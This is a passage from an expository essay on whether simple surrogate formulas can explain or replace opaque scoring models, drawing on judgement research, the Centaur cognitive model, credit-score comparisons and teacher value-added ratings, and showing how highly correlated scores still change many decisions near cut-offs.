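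If an input is missing, the surrogate attributes its influence to the available inputs that are correlated with it. For example, a score might depend only on X while the data contain only Z, where both have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.6. The best-fitting surrogate then gives Z a weight of 0.6, although changing Z would not change the score. This is why the COMPAS mimic cannot settle the dispute over how COMPAS treats race and age. Tan and colleagues see the similarity between the mimic's and the outcome model's curves for prior offences as a sign that the mimic is faithful. But a missing input that is correlated with prior offences could bend both curves in the same way.

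The surrogate must also be able to take the form of the true function. Dawes's equal-weight sum was a good substitute for the ellipse rule but would be a wrong description of it, because the sum implies that a change in size always has the same effect.

Finally, the inputs must vary separately. If X and Y correlate at 0.99, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.999, and even rounding the scores to whole numbers could make it hard to tell which input has the double weight. Having few data points causes a similar problem. Only 3% of the people in the COMPAS data were aged 18 to 20 and only 0.5% were over 70, so the mimic's age curve is least certain at both ends.

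Mairhöfer and colleagues tested how far a simplified model that matches a random forest's predictions also matches its use of inputs. They compared 12 ways of simplifying forests on 67 real data sets and in 11 simulations where they knew which inputs mattered. No method was best at everything. In the classification simulations, picking the forest's most typical tree came closest to the forest's use of inputs, but a different method had the best overall results on the real data. The researchers conclude that similar predictions are not enough to explain a forest. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) likewise finds that, in language models, matching predictions do not guarantee agreement about which inputs matter.

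### Fidelity or accuracy

Researchers wanted a surrogate's rules to be both faithful to the network and accurate about the world, but Zhou (2004) pointed out in *Rule Extraction* that these goals conflict. When the network gets a case wrong, the rules lose accuracy if they copy its answer and fidelity if they give the right one.

Zhou argued that how to judge the rules depends on their purpose. Someone who wants a readable model to use in place of the network should judge the rules by accuracy and ignore fidelity. Someone who wants to understand the network should judge them by fidelity and ignore accuracy. For that purpose, rules that are more accurate than the network are no better, because they hide its mistakes. By this standard, Goldberg's models of clinicians were good replacements but poor descriptions, because they outperformed the clinicians by leaving out their inconsistency.

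Bewley's *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* extends the argument to programs that act, such as driving software, where a small difference in one action leads to different situations later. Bewley describes earlier experiments in which the largest decision trees copied a driving program with over 99.9% accuracy on unseen data. Medium-sized trees copied it less closely but were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

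Readers may learn little about the world from even a faithful surrogate, because it reproduces whatever noise the opaque model has learned. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships it had found in Liu and Yang's unflawed models. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% for pairs of inputs chosen at random.

### Surrogates as idealisations

Critics such as Rudin object that a surrogate is a rationalisation rather than an explanation, because it calculates its output differently from the opaque model and sometimes gives a different answer. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts both facts but argues that a surrogate can still give real understanding, as scientific models do despite having the same two defects. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as if they never interacted, and its predictions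 are only approximately right, but students who learn it still come to understand why a heated gas expands.

Fleisher calls such deliberate falsehoods idealisations and names three benefits that help distinguish them from plain errors. They make a model simple enough for people to follow. They show which factors do not matter, as the ideal gas law does by setting the effect of interactions between molecules to zero. They also focus attention on one pattern by leaving out others. For example, a standard model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which isolates the long-run benefit of returning favours. In Fleisher's view, LIME does all three. It fits a weighted sum with few terms, gives unimportant inputs a weight of zero, and ignores large changes to the case, which are less useful to someone who wants to know how to get a different decision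 next time.

A false model can have all three features and still mislead, which is the main weakness of this defence. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that idealisation is legitimate but argues that Fleisher shows only that LIME aims at it, not that it succeeds. Sullivan's example of a failed idealisation is a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that assumed deposits from roads spread only 5 km while those from farms travelled much further. The assumption simplified the calculation, but it put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later removed it. Physicists, by contrast, can derive the conditions under which interactions between molecules hardly affect a gas, so they know when the gas law is safe to use.

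Sullivan considers two tests that a surrogate might have to pass. The first requires it to give the same output as the opaque model for every input. Passing would show only that another model can reach the same predictions, while the user usually wants the reasons for them. The second test, which Sullivan takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens, checks those reasons directly. The auditor removes the inputs that the surrogate marks as irrelevant, then reruns the opaque model to see whether the decision stays the same. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied this test to LIME or to SHAP, a related method. But researchers had designed models to hide their most important input from both methods, and had succeeded, which suggests that neither would pass reliably.

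Fleisher concedes that explanation methods often disagree and that well-supported uses may be rare for now. Fleisher claims only that nothing in principle rules such uses out, and Tan and colleagues' New York mimic supports this claim. The mimic gave 37 inputs a weight of zero, and because the formula is public, anyone can confirm that removing them changes no score. To run the same check on COMPAS, an outsider would have to run the secret model again with inputs removed, but the public data contain only the scores it has already given.

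## The case that matching outputs leave the explanation open

Suppose the vendor let the county's analyst run the secret model on any case, and the analyst found a short formula that returned the same score every time. Some researchers hold that this would not explain why the defence lawyer's client got an 8, because different calculations can produce the same scores, and a match between scores cannot show which calculation the model performs. They can accept the formula as a replacement for the model, or as a summary of its behaviour, and deny only that the agreement is enough to explain a score.

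### Hoffman's judges

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, was the first to state this position clearly. The opaque models in his study were human judges. He gave them numerical profiles of people, asked them to rate each person, and fitted a weighted sum of the profile numbers to the ratings as a surrogate for the judges.

Suppose that the following equation predicts a judge's ratings J from two items of information, X and Y, with 95% accuracy:

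J = √(X² + Y² + 2XY)

The expression under the root is (X + Y)², so J = X + Y predicts the ratings just as well as the original equation, provided X + Y is not negative. No set of ratings could favour either equation, even though the original involves squares, a product and a root and the simpler one only an addition. Hoffman concluded that even perfect prediction would not show that anyone had discovered the mental process.

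Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Chemical analysis gives the same result for calcite and aragonite, calcium carbonate, but optical tests show that they are different crystals, because their atoms are arranged differently. When a crystal's structure changes but its composition does not, as when aragonite slowly turns into calcite, mineralogists call the result a paramorph. Hoffman thought that a regression describes a judge as a chemical formula describes a crystal. The regression accounts for some properties and predicts the results of some further tests, but nobody knows how completely or accurately it represents the underlying process.

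This did not trouble him, because he thought a scientific model need not resemble anything inside the judge as long as it predicts well and has testable consequences. He defined "mental process" as simply the relation between the information and the judgement. He wanted to use regressions to learn which information mattered most to a judge, how judges differed, and whether training made their use of information more complex.

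His own results show how much a model's fit can differ from its value as an explanation. Two people, Judges 15 and 18, rated the intelligence of 100 others from nine items of information. The weighted sum of these items correlated at 0.948 with Judge 15's ratings and at 0.829 with Judge 18's. Neither judge was fully consistent: when they rated the same profiles some days later, their new ratings correlated with their old ones at 0.876 for Judge 15 and 0.836 for Judge 18. Dividing each model's correlation by the square root of the judge's retest correlation corrects for this inconsistency, and gives slightly over 1 for Judge 15 and 0.907 for Judge 18. The sum therefore captured virtually all the consistent variance in Judge 15's ratings, but missed 17.7% of it in Judge 18's.

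Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the nine items to show how much each had mattered. Judge 18's points agreed closely with the regression's weights, while Judge 15's differed markedly on three items, even though the regression fitted Judge 15 better. Judge 15 may not have known how the ratings came about, or the regression may have had the wrong weights despite its fit, and the correlation is not enough to tell which.

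Hoffman was less careful about another judge, Psychologist D, who rated people's sociability from eight personality scales. D claimed to look mainly for extreme scores and to consider some scales only in pairs, when both were very high or very low. A model that followed this description correlated at 0.88 with D's ratings, and a plain weighted sum at 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, though he admitted that generalising from one person was perhaps reckless. He was treating the better-fitting model as the better account of D's thinking, which he should have doubted given his own argument about equivalent models.

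### Birnbaum's two tables

By the early 1970s psychologists were using correlations to choose between theories of judgement. Einhorn found that a multiplicative model correlated better than an additive one with the rankings of 32 of 37 people who compared hypothetical jobs. In 1971 Goldberg returned to the 29 psychologists whose ratings he had modelled before and found the additive model better for all of them. Both assumed that the model with the higher correlation better described how people judge.

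In *The Devil Rides Again*, Birnbaum (1973) tested that assumption on invented, noise-free data for which he knew the right answer. The first table might contain a clinician's ratings of neuroticism based on two test scores.

| Second score | First score 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 27 | 30 | 33 | 36 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 34 |
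| 3 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 |

Every rating follows one multiplicative rule:

rating = 30 + (first score − 6) × (4 − second score)

The best additive formula, 15 + 2 × first score + 1.5 × second score, correlates at 0.930 with these ratings. The multiplicative model in its usual form, rating = a × (first score)ᵇ × (second score)ᶜ, reaches only 0.899. Anyone choosing by correlation would pick the additive model, although the data are perfectly multiplicative.

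The additive formula does well because most of the variation in the table is additive. The ratings have a variance of 26. The average effect of the first score accounts for 21 of this and the average effect of the second for 1.5. The remaining 3.5, or 13%, comes from the way each score changes the effect of the other. An explanation that omits this part can get the direction of an effect wrong. According to the additive formula, raising the second score from 1 to 3 always adds 3 points to the rating, but for a patient whose first score is 8, the rating falls from 36 to 32.

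The multiplicative model fits worse because its zero points are in the wrong place. Researchers usually fit it by taking logarithms of the scores and the rating, which turns the product into a sum. This assumes that one score has no effect when the other is 0, and that the rating is then 0. In the table, the second score has no effect when the first is 6, and the rating is then 30. The zero of a psychological test is usually arbitrary, so it need not match the zero in the model. The multiplicative model fits perfectly if the researcher measures the rating from 30, the first score from 6, and the second score downwards from 4.

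The second table shows the opposite mistake. The numbers might be ratings of how attractive various jobs are, given two features of each.

| Second feature | First feature 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| 8 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
| 4 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| 1 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |

Doubling either feature adds exactly one point, whatever the value of the other, so the data are additive. Yet the multiplicative model correlates with them at 0.998, and the linear model at only 0.933. In the linear model, each extra unit has the same effect, so going from 8 to 16 adds eight times as much as going from 1 to 2. The multiplicative model takes the logarithm of each feature, which spaces the values correctly. It also wrongly takes the logarithm of the rating, but between 14 and 22 the logarithm is so nearly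 a straight line that this barely affects the fit. Birnbaum thought real data would often look like this, because people's ratings of quantities such as incomes tend to rise with the logarithm of the quantity.

A simple plot shows that the model is wrong in both cases. The researcher puts the first cue on the horizontal axis and the rating on the vertical axis, and draws a separate curve for each level of the second cue. If the cues add, the curves are parallel, meaning the vertical gap between any two is constant. The first table gives three straight lines with slopes of 3, 2 and 1 that cross where the first score is 6, which no additive model can produce. The second table gives five parallel curves, each one point above the last. Both wrong models appear to fit well in the more usual plot of actual ratings against predicted ones.

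Birnbaum recommended functional measurement, which makes the same check statistically. It estimates the value of each level of a cue from the ratings themselves, then tests whether the curves are parallel. The test works best when the data cover every combination of levels, which past records rarely do. A county may have no twenty-year-olds with ten convictions, so the analyst could not draw that part of the curve. If the selection of cases is unlucky, a seriously wrong model can fit well and the analyst will have no way to find the fault. An analyst who can run the secret program on invented defendants can fill the gaps in the data.

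Birnbaum's objection is to the correlation coefficient, which can stay high when two models disagree about how the inputs combine. His plot also uses only inputs and outputs, and it gives the right answer. A well-designed test of outputs can therefore reveal more than Hoffman's argument might suggest, but it cannot distinguish two formulas that agree on every possible case, as Hoffman's do.

### Meehl's clinicians again

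Goldberg used ratings that 29 psychologists had made in an earlier experiment by Paul Meehl. These ratings became the standard evidence that clinicians judge as if they were adding up weighted scores, however subtle they believe their judgment to be. Ganzach (1995), in *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, reanalysed the ratings and found that several nonlinear models fitted them better than the weighted sum did.

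These models added a measure of scatter, which is how far a patient's scores on a group of scales lie from their own average:

scatter = √(sum of (score − average score)²)

Suppose that one patient scores 70 on two scales related to psychosis, while another scores 90 on one and 50 on the other. Both patients total 140, so a sum that weights the scales equally treats them alike. But the scatter is 0 for the first patient and 28 for the second, and the psychologists tended to rate patients with high scatter on these scales as more psychotic. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, explains that this was sensible because, under the diagnostic system of the time, one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis. Scatter among the neurotic scales made a rating of psychosis less likely.

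Goldberg had earlier tested 65 such rules that clinicians commonly used. Only one was related to the part of the diagnosis that a linear model missed, no more than chance would produce. Ganzach instead looked for rules in the psychologists' ratings and found that they also slightly improved predictions of the hospitals' diagnoses. When he fitted the models to one group of patients and tested them on another, adding the two scatter measures raised the correlation with the diagnosis from 0.44 to 0.46. With the groups swapped, it rose from 0.41 to 0.45.

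Ignoring scatter would make forecasts of the diagnoses only slightly worse, which fits what Dawes had found about simple sums. But the weighted sum left out something systematic in how the psychologists judged. By Birnbaum's reasoning, the better fit of the scatter models does not prove that the psychologists used scatter either. Ganzach has somewhat stronger evidence that they did. The psychologists whose ratings depended most on psychotic scatter were also better at predicting the part of the diagnosis that a weighted sum could not, with a correlation of 0.57 across the 29 psychologists. Another rule that gives extra weight to the highest score might explain this equally well.

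### Rudin's argument from perfect fidelity

Rudin argues against explaining opaque models at all, because a surrogate differs from the model it is meant to explain. If an explanation were completely faithful to what the original model computes, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. So if the original is still needed, the surrogate must be wrong somewhere.

This argument is persuasive for a model that is opaque because of its complexity, since a perfect copy that people could read would show that the complexity was unnecessary. But Rudin also counts secret models as black boxes, and a secret model may be simple. Tan and colleagues' mimic recovered the New York weapon formula exactly. If an agency had kept that formula secret and used it to score people, the mimic would have been a perfect copy of a black box. The people being scored would still have needed the mimic,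 because the agency would have kept using the original without showing it to them.

"Completely faithful" also has two meanings, matching a model's outputs and matching the steps that produce them. Vidal and Schiffer's single tree has perfect prediction fidelity to its random forest, yet it reaches the same outputs by different steps. Rudin considers a difference in steps more important than a difference in outputs, since a surrogate might match a model almost perfectly while using completely different inputs, such as race in place of age and criminal history. Hoffman had made the same objection, which applies even if the surrogate never gives a wrong answer.

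Rudin then considers a surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. A tenth of its explanations are wrong, so in Rudin's view nobody can trust the explanations or the black box. Whether those errors should cast doubt on the other explanations depends on whether users can identify them, which they usually can. If the black box has labelled a client high-risk, the client's lawyer can check whether the surrogate gives the same label, and discard its explanation if it does not. The errors may also cluster. A surrogate that agrees with the black box about all 800 defendants over 25, but only about half of the 200 younger ones, has an overall agreement of 90%. A lawyer could ignore those errors if the client were forty, but should not use the surrogate for a client of twenty.

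The larger problem is in the 90% of cases where the labels match. There the surrogate has given the right answer, but it may have done so for the wrong reasons, and the lawyer cannot tell from the labels. The share of misleading explanations could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 100%. An explanation can also be correct but give too little information. Rudin's example is heat maps that mark which parts of a photograph influenced a neural network. For one photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

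Rudin's last step, from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the black box, applies only to people who trusted the black box because of the explanation. The county can compare the secret scores with records of who reoffended, and a bad surrogate does not change the result of that comparison.

The argument also does not apply to a surrogate that people use only as a summary. Rudin agrees, and proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Scores can tend to rise with the number of prior convictions across a thousand defendants even if the pattern fails for a hundred of them, and the 90% then measures how good the summary is. An auditor can use the summary to see how scores vary across the county, but the lawyer cannot use it to learn what produced one client's score of 8.

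### Centaur

The same dispute returned to psychology in 2025, on a far larger scale. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama, trained further on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments. The researchers transcribed every experiment into ordinary language. Centaur reads the transcript of a session so far and gives a probability for each choice the person might make next. As in Hoffman's work, human judgement is the opaque system and the model is a surrogate for it, but this surrogate is also opaque.

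Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with specialised models of cognition on participants excluded from the training data. Centaur predicted their choices better in all but one experiment. It typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur also did better when the experiments were changed, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets in the cover story or adding a third option to a two-option gambling task. Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind and reported that its internal activity had become more similar to human brain activity.

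Critics say that Centaur does not explain human cognition. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) praise the collection of data but argue that a theory of cognition has to rule something out. For example, no serious theory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur could learn that pattern as readily as the true one if it were in the data. They conclude that Centaur models behaviour without cognition. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) add that it behaves in wildly implausible ways when researchers make simple changes to an experiment or give it absurd instructions. They doubt that psychologists would have learned anything about why people choose as they do even if Centaur had behaved plausibly.

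Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, find Centaur's close fit to human behaviour unsurprising, because its training rewarded agreement with human responses. They call inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like outputs the "ascription fallacy". They also gave other language models a description of one standard decision task, without training them on it, and some fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. In similar tests, some models without Centaur's special training also matched brain activity well. A close fit on the decision task apparently doesn't require what Centaur learned from human choices.

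Experiments can answer the narrower question of whether Centaur uses the information that the participants used. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, suspected that it does not. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on four tasks by altering the transcripts. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when the instructions were removed, and also when it was given a false instruction always to answer "J". When everything except the past choices was removed, it still beat them on two of the four.

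Liu and Ding infer that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers. But the false instruction is weak evidence for this, because the rest of the transcript showed people pressing other keys, and a good predictor of their next choice should have ignored the instruction. Centaur also did significantly better with the original transcripts in every comparison, so it was using some of the information Liu and Ding removed.

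Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on fourteen smaller models that they had trained on the same data. Across 27 experiments, they kept the choices and the layout of the transcripts but replaced what the participants saw, and the feedback they received, with placeholders. The models lost 75.7% of the information they had learned and did worse than chance. This is strong evidence that models of this type do not rely only on the choices and layout, though Oh and Gobet did not run the test on Centaur itself. They still do not regard the models as theories, because the models do not specify a mechanism. They instead use the models to estimate how much of people's behaviour can be predicted, so that theorists can see how much their own models still miss. They trust that estimate only for the kinds of experiment in the training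 data.

Centaur's creators had used it in much the same way. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated as good or bad. A simple rule described their choices fairly well: take the product with more good ratings, and in a tie follow the best expert. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that the rule got wrong. In all of these, people had chosen a product that had fewer good ratings but was liked by a more reliable expert. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two strategies, counting good ratings and following the best expert. The new model fitted as well as Centaur and was still readable. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) have since automated the procedure in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, using a language model to propose the revisions. Centaur's predictions don't explain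 people's choices, but they show which of the readable model's errors are worth explaining. The new model's good fit doesn't establish whether people really average the two strategies.

Binz and Schulz, two of Centaur's creators, have moved closer to its critics. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) classes Centaur as a black box and calls a good fit necessary but not sufficient for a model of cognition. Their alternative, CORE, combines long-established ideas about memory: it stores new information only to the extent that its memory failed to predict it, lets old associations fade at a rate that depends on the context, and stacks several such memories. With about a hundred-thousandth of Centaur's parameters, CORE predicted new participants' choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. Part of that lead may come from CORE's training on a newer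 collection of experiments. But CORE also beat a standard neural network of matched configuration in all 62 studies.

Binz and Schulz then tested more than fit by running CORE through the experiments as a participant and checking whether it reproduced the effects that the original studies had reported. It reproduced 50 of 67, while a version with only one layer of memory reproduced 22. In one of the effects that CORE failed to reproduce, people confuse two rules less if they practise them one at a time. An overall measure of fit would have hidden this difference from human learning. The comparison with the single-layer version shows that CORE needs more than one layer of memory to behave as people do. This is a more limited conclusion than the paper's title, because people might produce the same behaviour in another way.

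## Do highly correlated scores lead to the same decisions?

The county has to turn its scores into decisions because a judge must either detain a defendant or release them. Suppose it flags everyone who scores above a cut-off. The analyst's formula could replace the secret model without changing any decision if every defendant stayed on the same side of the cut-off. A high correlation doesn't guarantee this, but if the scores follow a known distribution, we can use the correlation to estimate how many decisions would change.

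### A single cut-off

If the two scores are jointly normal and each model flags the higher-scoring half of the defendants, the models disagree about this share of them:

arccos(r) / π

Here arccos(r) is the angle, in radians, whose cosine is r. To see why, rescale both scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and write the opaque score as

f = r·g + √(1 − r²)·e

where e is the residual, rescaled in the same way. Plot each defendant as a point, with g on the horizontal axis and e on the vertical. Since g and e are independent and follow the same bell curve, the points form a round cloud, equally dense in every direction from the centre. The simple model flags everyone to the right of the vertical axis. The opaque model flags everyone to the right of a tilted line, which is the vertical axis turned through the angle arccos(r). The models disagree about the people between the two lines, who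 fill two opposite wedges. Together the wedges take up 2·arccos(r) of the full circle of 2π.

At r = 0.95 the angle is about 18 degrees, and one defendant in ten gets a different decision. The table also shows how often the decisions differ when each model flags only the top tenth.

| r | Flagging the top half: share of all defendants treated differently | Flagging the top tenth: share of all defendants treated differently | Flagging the top tenth: share of those one model flags whom the other does not |
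|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 14.4% | 6.2% | 31% |
| 0.95 | 10.1% | 4.4% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 2.0% | 10% |
| 0.999 | 1.4% | 0.6% | 3% |

With a stricter cut-off, the two scores disagree about fewer people in total, but about a larger share of those flagged. At r = 0.95, the formula would release 22% of the people whom the secret model puts in the top tenth. Disagreement shrinks slowly as r rises. Halving it requires cutting the gap between r and 1 to about a quarter of its size, for example by raising r from 0.95 to 0.9875.

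The decisions that change are concentrated near the cut-off. When r is 0.95 and the cut-off is the median, a defendant whose formula score is a tenth of a standard deviation above the cut-off has a 38% chance of falling below it on the secret model. The chance drops to 6% at half a standard deviation and about 0.1% at a full standard deviation. Borderline defendants who are jailed spend as long in jail as other defendants, so these changes matter to them. The analyst could still fairly defend the formula's accuracy by arguing that either model might reasonably have decided these cases the other way.

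### Credit scores in four categories

Americans who buy their own credit score often get one from a different model than their lender uses, and Congress told the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to find out whether this harms them. The CFPB's *Analysis of Differences between Consumer- and Creditor-Purchased Credit Scores* (2012) compared FICO, which dominated lending, with VantageScore, its main rival, and with the "educational" scores that credit-reporting agencies sell to the public. Three agencies each supplied a random sample of 200,000 files. All these scores are proprietary, so none is a transparent baseline, but applying cut-offs to two correlated scores works the same way whether or not one of them is transparent.

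The CFPB sorted people into four categories of credit quality, with boundaries at FICO scores of 620, 680 and 740. These are the results for the agency in its main analysis, with correlations between people's percentile ranks:

| Scores compared | Correlation | Same category | One category apart | Two or more apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO and educational | 0.93 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| VantageScore and educational | 0.93 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
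| FICO and VantageScore | 0.90 | 73% | 24% | 3% |

Adding up the cells of the CFPB's table for FICO and VantageScore shows that the two scores put about 7% of people on different sides of the lowest of the three category boundaries and about 12% on different sides of the highest. If the scores had been jointly normal with a correlation of 0.90, the figures would have been about 12% and 14%. The real scores differed less often at the lowest boundary because they matched more closely for risky borrowers. Below the median, the risk of default ranged from roughly 5% to over 60%, while above it nobody's risk was much more than 5%, so there were smaller differences in risk for the models to detect. The lowest boundary also had the greatest consequences, since Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders, generally refused to buy loans made to people with FICO scores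 under 620.

The other two agencies' results show that a higher correlation does not always mean more matching decisions. FICO and educational scores correlated at 0.90 at one agency and 0.92 at the other, yet 80% of people kept their category at the first and only 75% at the second. Part of the reason is a difference in scale. At the second agency, 46% of people had FICO scores above 740, but only 38% had educational scores that high, so at least 8% would have changed category even if the two models had ranked everyone identically. The lowest agreement in the study was 68%, for both comparisons with VantageScore at the first of these agencies.

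The CFPB and the credit-reporting industry drew opposite conclusions from the study. The CFPB's press release, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Study Finds Credit Scores Used by Consumers and Lenders Can Differ* (2012), warned that one consumer in five would probably receive a meaningfully different score from the one a lender would see. A difference was meaningful if the consumer would be likely to qualify for different credit offers. The same day, the industry's trade body, the Consumer Data Industry Association (CDIA), responded with *CFPB Clears Up Consumer Confusion About Credit Scores* (2012), which quoted the high correlations and the 73–80% agreement and said the study "puts an end to the debate over the value of educational scores".

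Both accounts use accurate figures. The CDIA, whose members sell the scores, left out the people who changed category, while the CFPB's "one in five" is the low end of a range that reaches 27% in the table. People can rely on the CDIA's reading for a rough idea of their credit standing, but anyone about to apply for a mortgage needs the CFPB's, because they cannot know in advance whether their category changes. The four categories only approximate how lenders use scores, and the CFPB notes that narrower ones would produce fewer matches.

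### Mortgage prices

Mortgage lenders long relied on FICO scores alone but can now choose VantageScore instead (Rodriguez, 2026, *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*). *Cracking the tape* (2026), by the actuarial firm Milliman, compared VantageScore 4.0 with a new FICO score, 10T, on 46 million loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had bought. The scores correlated at 0.85, and their averages were only two points apart. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge fees that depend on which of several narrow score bands a borrower falls into, and only 51.8% of the loans fell into the same band under both scores. Another 28.8% were one band apart, 13.1% were two apart and 6.4% were three or more apart. Milliman calls correlation "informative but limited" because it does not show differences in price.

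FICO, which has an interest in results like these, commissioned a related paper by the same two Milliman analysts and a colleague, Glowacki, Huff and Nunez-Magana's *Analysis of FICO Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0 predictive power* (2026). VantageScore's *Milliman Misleads* objects to an earlier Milliman pricing analysis, arguing that a fee table designed for one score should not be assumed to apply to another. The objection has some force here too. In this sample, 48.7% of the loans have a VantageScore of 780 or above and 43.7% have a FICO 10T score in that range, so the two scores would fall on opposite sides of a shared 780 cut-off for at least 5% of loans because of scale alone. A separate table for each score could remove that part of the disagreement, but not the part caused by ranking borrowers differently. Sinnock (2026), in *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*,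 reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have unified their pricing for VantageScore 4.0 and the older Classic FICO. They have yet to adopt FICO 10T, so Milliman's comparison is still hypothetical for that score.

Prosperity Now's *From Scores to Signals*, a report hosted by VantageScore, found far less disagreement. It compared VantageScore 4.0 with Classic FICO on 44.7 million loans, and about 1% received materially different classifications. The larger group in that 1% had FICO scores of at least 740 but VantageScores below 660. Milliman's figure is also small under a similarly strict standard, with 1.8% of loans four or more bands apart. Most of the gap between 1% and 48% therefore seems to come from how each report defines a different decision. A borrower who pays a higher fee after moving one band would count only in Milliman's 48%.

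Milliman's *Cracking the tape* (2024) compared Classic FICO with VantageScore 4.0 on 4.07 million loans and found a correlation of only 0.73. Lenders had already used Classic FICO to approve those loans, which removed most of the low scores and probably lowered the correlation. An auditor who sees only approved borrowers therefore cannot assume that the correlation is the same for all applicants.

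### Teacher ratings

Changed decisions may affect all groups equally or mostly affect one. The CFPB found no sign that any of the credit scores it studied systematically favoured a group. In the main sample, for example, the typical young consumer ranked between the 31st and 35th percentile on all three scores. Teacher ratings have been less even across groups.

Many American states rate teachers with value-added models, which estimate how much a teacher has added to pupils' test results. The simplest model subtracts each pupil's score last year from this year's and averages the gains over the class. EVAAS, one of the most complex, combines up to five years of results in several subjects and includes pupils with missing scores. *Comparisons Among Various Educational Assessment Value-added Models* (Sanders, 2006) applied both to fifth-grade mathematics results from a total of 272 classrooms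 in two urban districts. The simple model is a true baseline because nobody fitted it to EVAAS's output.

The two sets of estimates were highly correlated, but the average gain marked many more classrooms as clearly above or below average. It also missed some that EVAAS identified. Sanders concluded that a high correlation is "totally insufficient to judge their relative equivalence", and that districts should never use the average gain. Sanders created EVAAS, and SAS, the software company that published the paper, was selling EVAAS as a service. The point about correlation holds regardless, but the case for EVAAS is weaker, because a more cautious model will flag fewer classrooms whether or not it is more accurate. Sanders called many of the extra flags almost certainly false and cited simulations in EVAAS's favour, but had no independent measure of teaching in the two districts to check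 the flags against.

Researchers with no commercial interest in the ratings have also found that teachers change category when the model changes. *Does the Model Matter?* (Goldhaber, Walch and Gabele, 2012) describes a reanalysis by Briggs and Domingue of ratings of named teachers that the *Los Angeles Times* had published. Adding more information about pupils and teachers to the model gave ratings that correlated with the originals at 0.92 in mathematics and 0.79 in reading. When Briggs and Domingue divided teachers into five groups, only about 60% stayed in the same group in mathematics and 46% in reading. This is about what those correlations would produce if the scores were jointly normal and cut into five equal groups, in which case about 61% and 46% of teachers would stay in the same group.

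Two models can produce highly correlated scores and still rank some groups of teachers differently. Goldhaber and colleagues compared two models for rating teachers, using data from North Carolina. One used only each pupil's previous score, and the other added facts such as family poverty and parents' education. The two sets of teacher scores correlated at 0.97, but the simpler model ranked teachers of the most advantaged classes about 7 percentile points higher than the other model did, and teachers of the most disadvantaged classes about 8 points lower.

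A study of Missouri schools, *The Sensitivity of Value-Added Estimates to Specification Adjustments* (2014), found the same pattern. Correlations between its models were typically 0.90 or more. Its richest model used three years of earlier scores and pupils' backgrounds, and its sparsest used one earlier score. The two correlated at 0.903, but the sparse model systematically favoured schools with few poor pupils. In another version, which first removed the differences that pupils' characteristics could predict, the correlation was 0.947 and the bias towards such schools almost disappeared. In that version, even the sparse model included the school's average earlier score, which reflects much of the effect of poverty. Neither version is known to be right. The first probably overrates advantaged schools, and the second may hide poor teaching in disadvantaged ones.

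A teacher who stays in a poor school would lose those 8 points every year, while chance variation tends to even out over a career. The loss therefore matters even if, as a defender of the simple model could argue, teachers' ratings change far more from one year to the next than they do between models. Goldhaber and colleagues cite research from Florida in which only about a third of the teachers in the top fifth ranked there again the following year.

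### Counting the changed decisions

To test the formula, the county analyst can run both models on the same recent defendants, apply the county's real cut-off and count the people whose decision changes. If the two scores use different scales, the analyst should first set the formula's cut-off so that it flags as many people as the secret model does. Otherwise a difference in scale, which the county could easily correct, will look like a disagreement about which people to flag.

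Suppose each model flags 100 of 1,000 defendants, and the two models' scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.95. After switching models, the county would still detain 100 people, but about 22 of them would be people the old model did not flag, and about 22 people it did flag would go free. Comparing totals would miss this, so the analyst should report both groups, broken down by age, sex, race and anything else the county has a duty to consider. If most of the newly detained are under 21, the county needs to know that before it cancels the contract, even though 95.6% of decisions stay the same.

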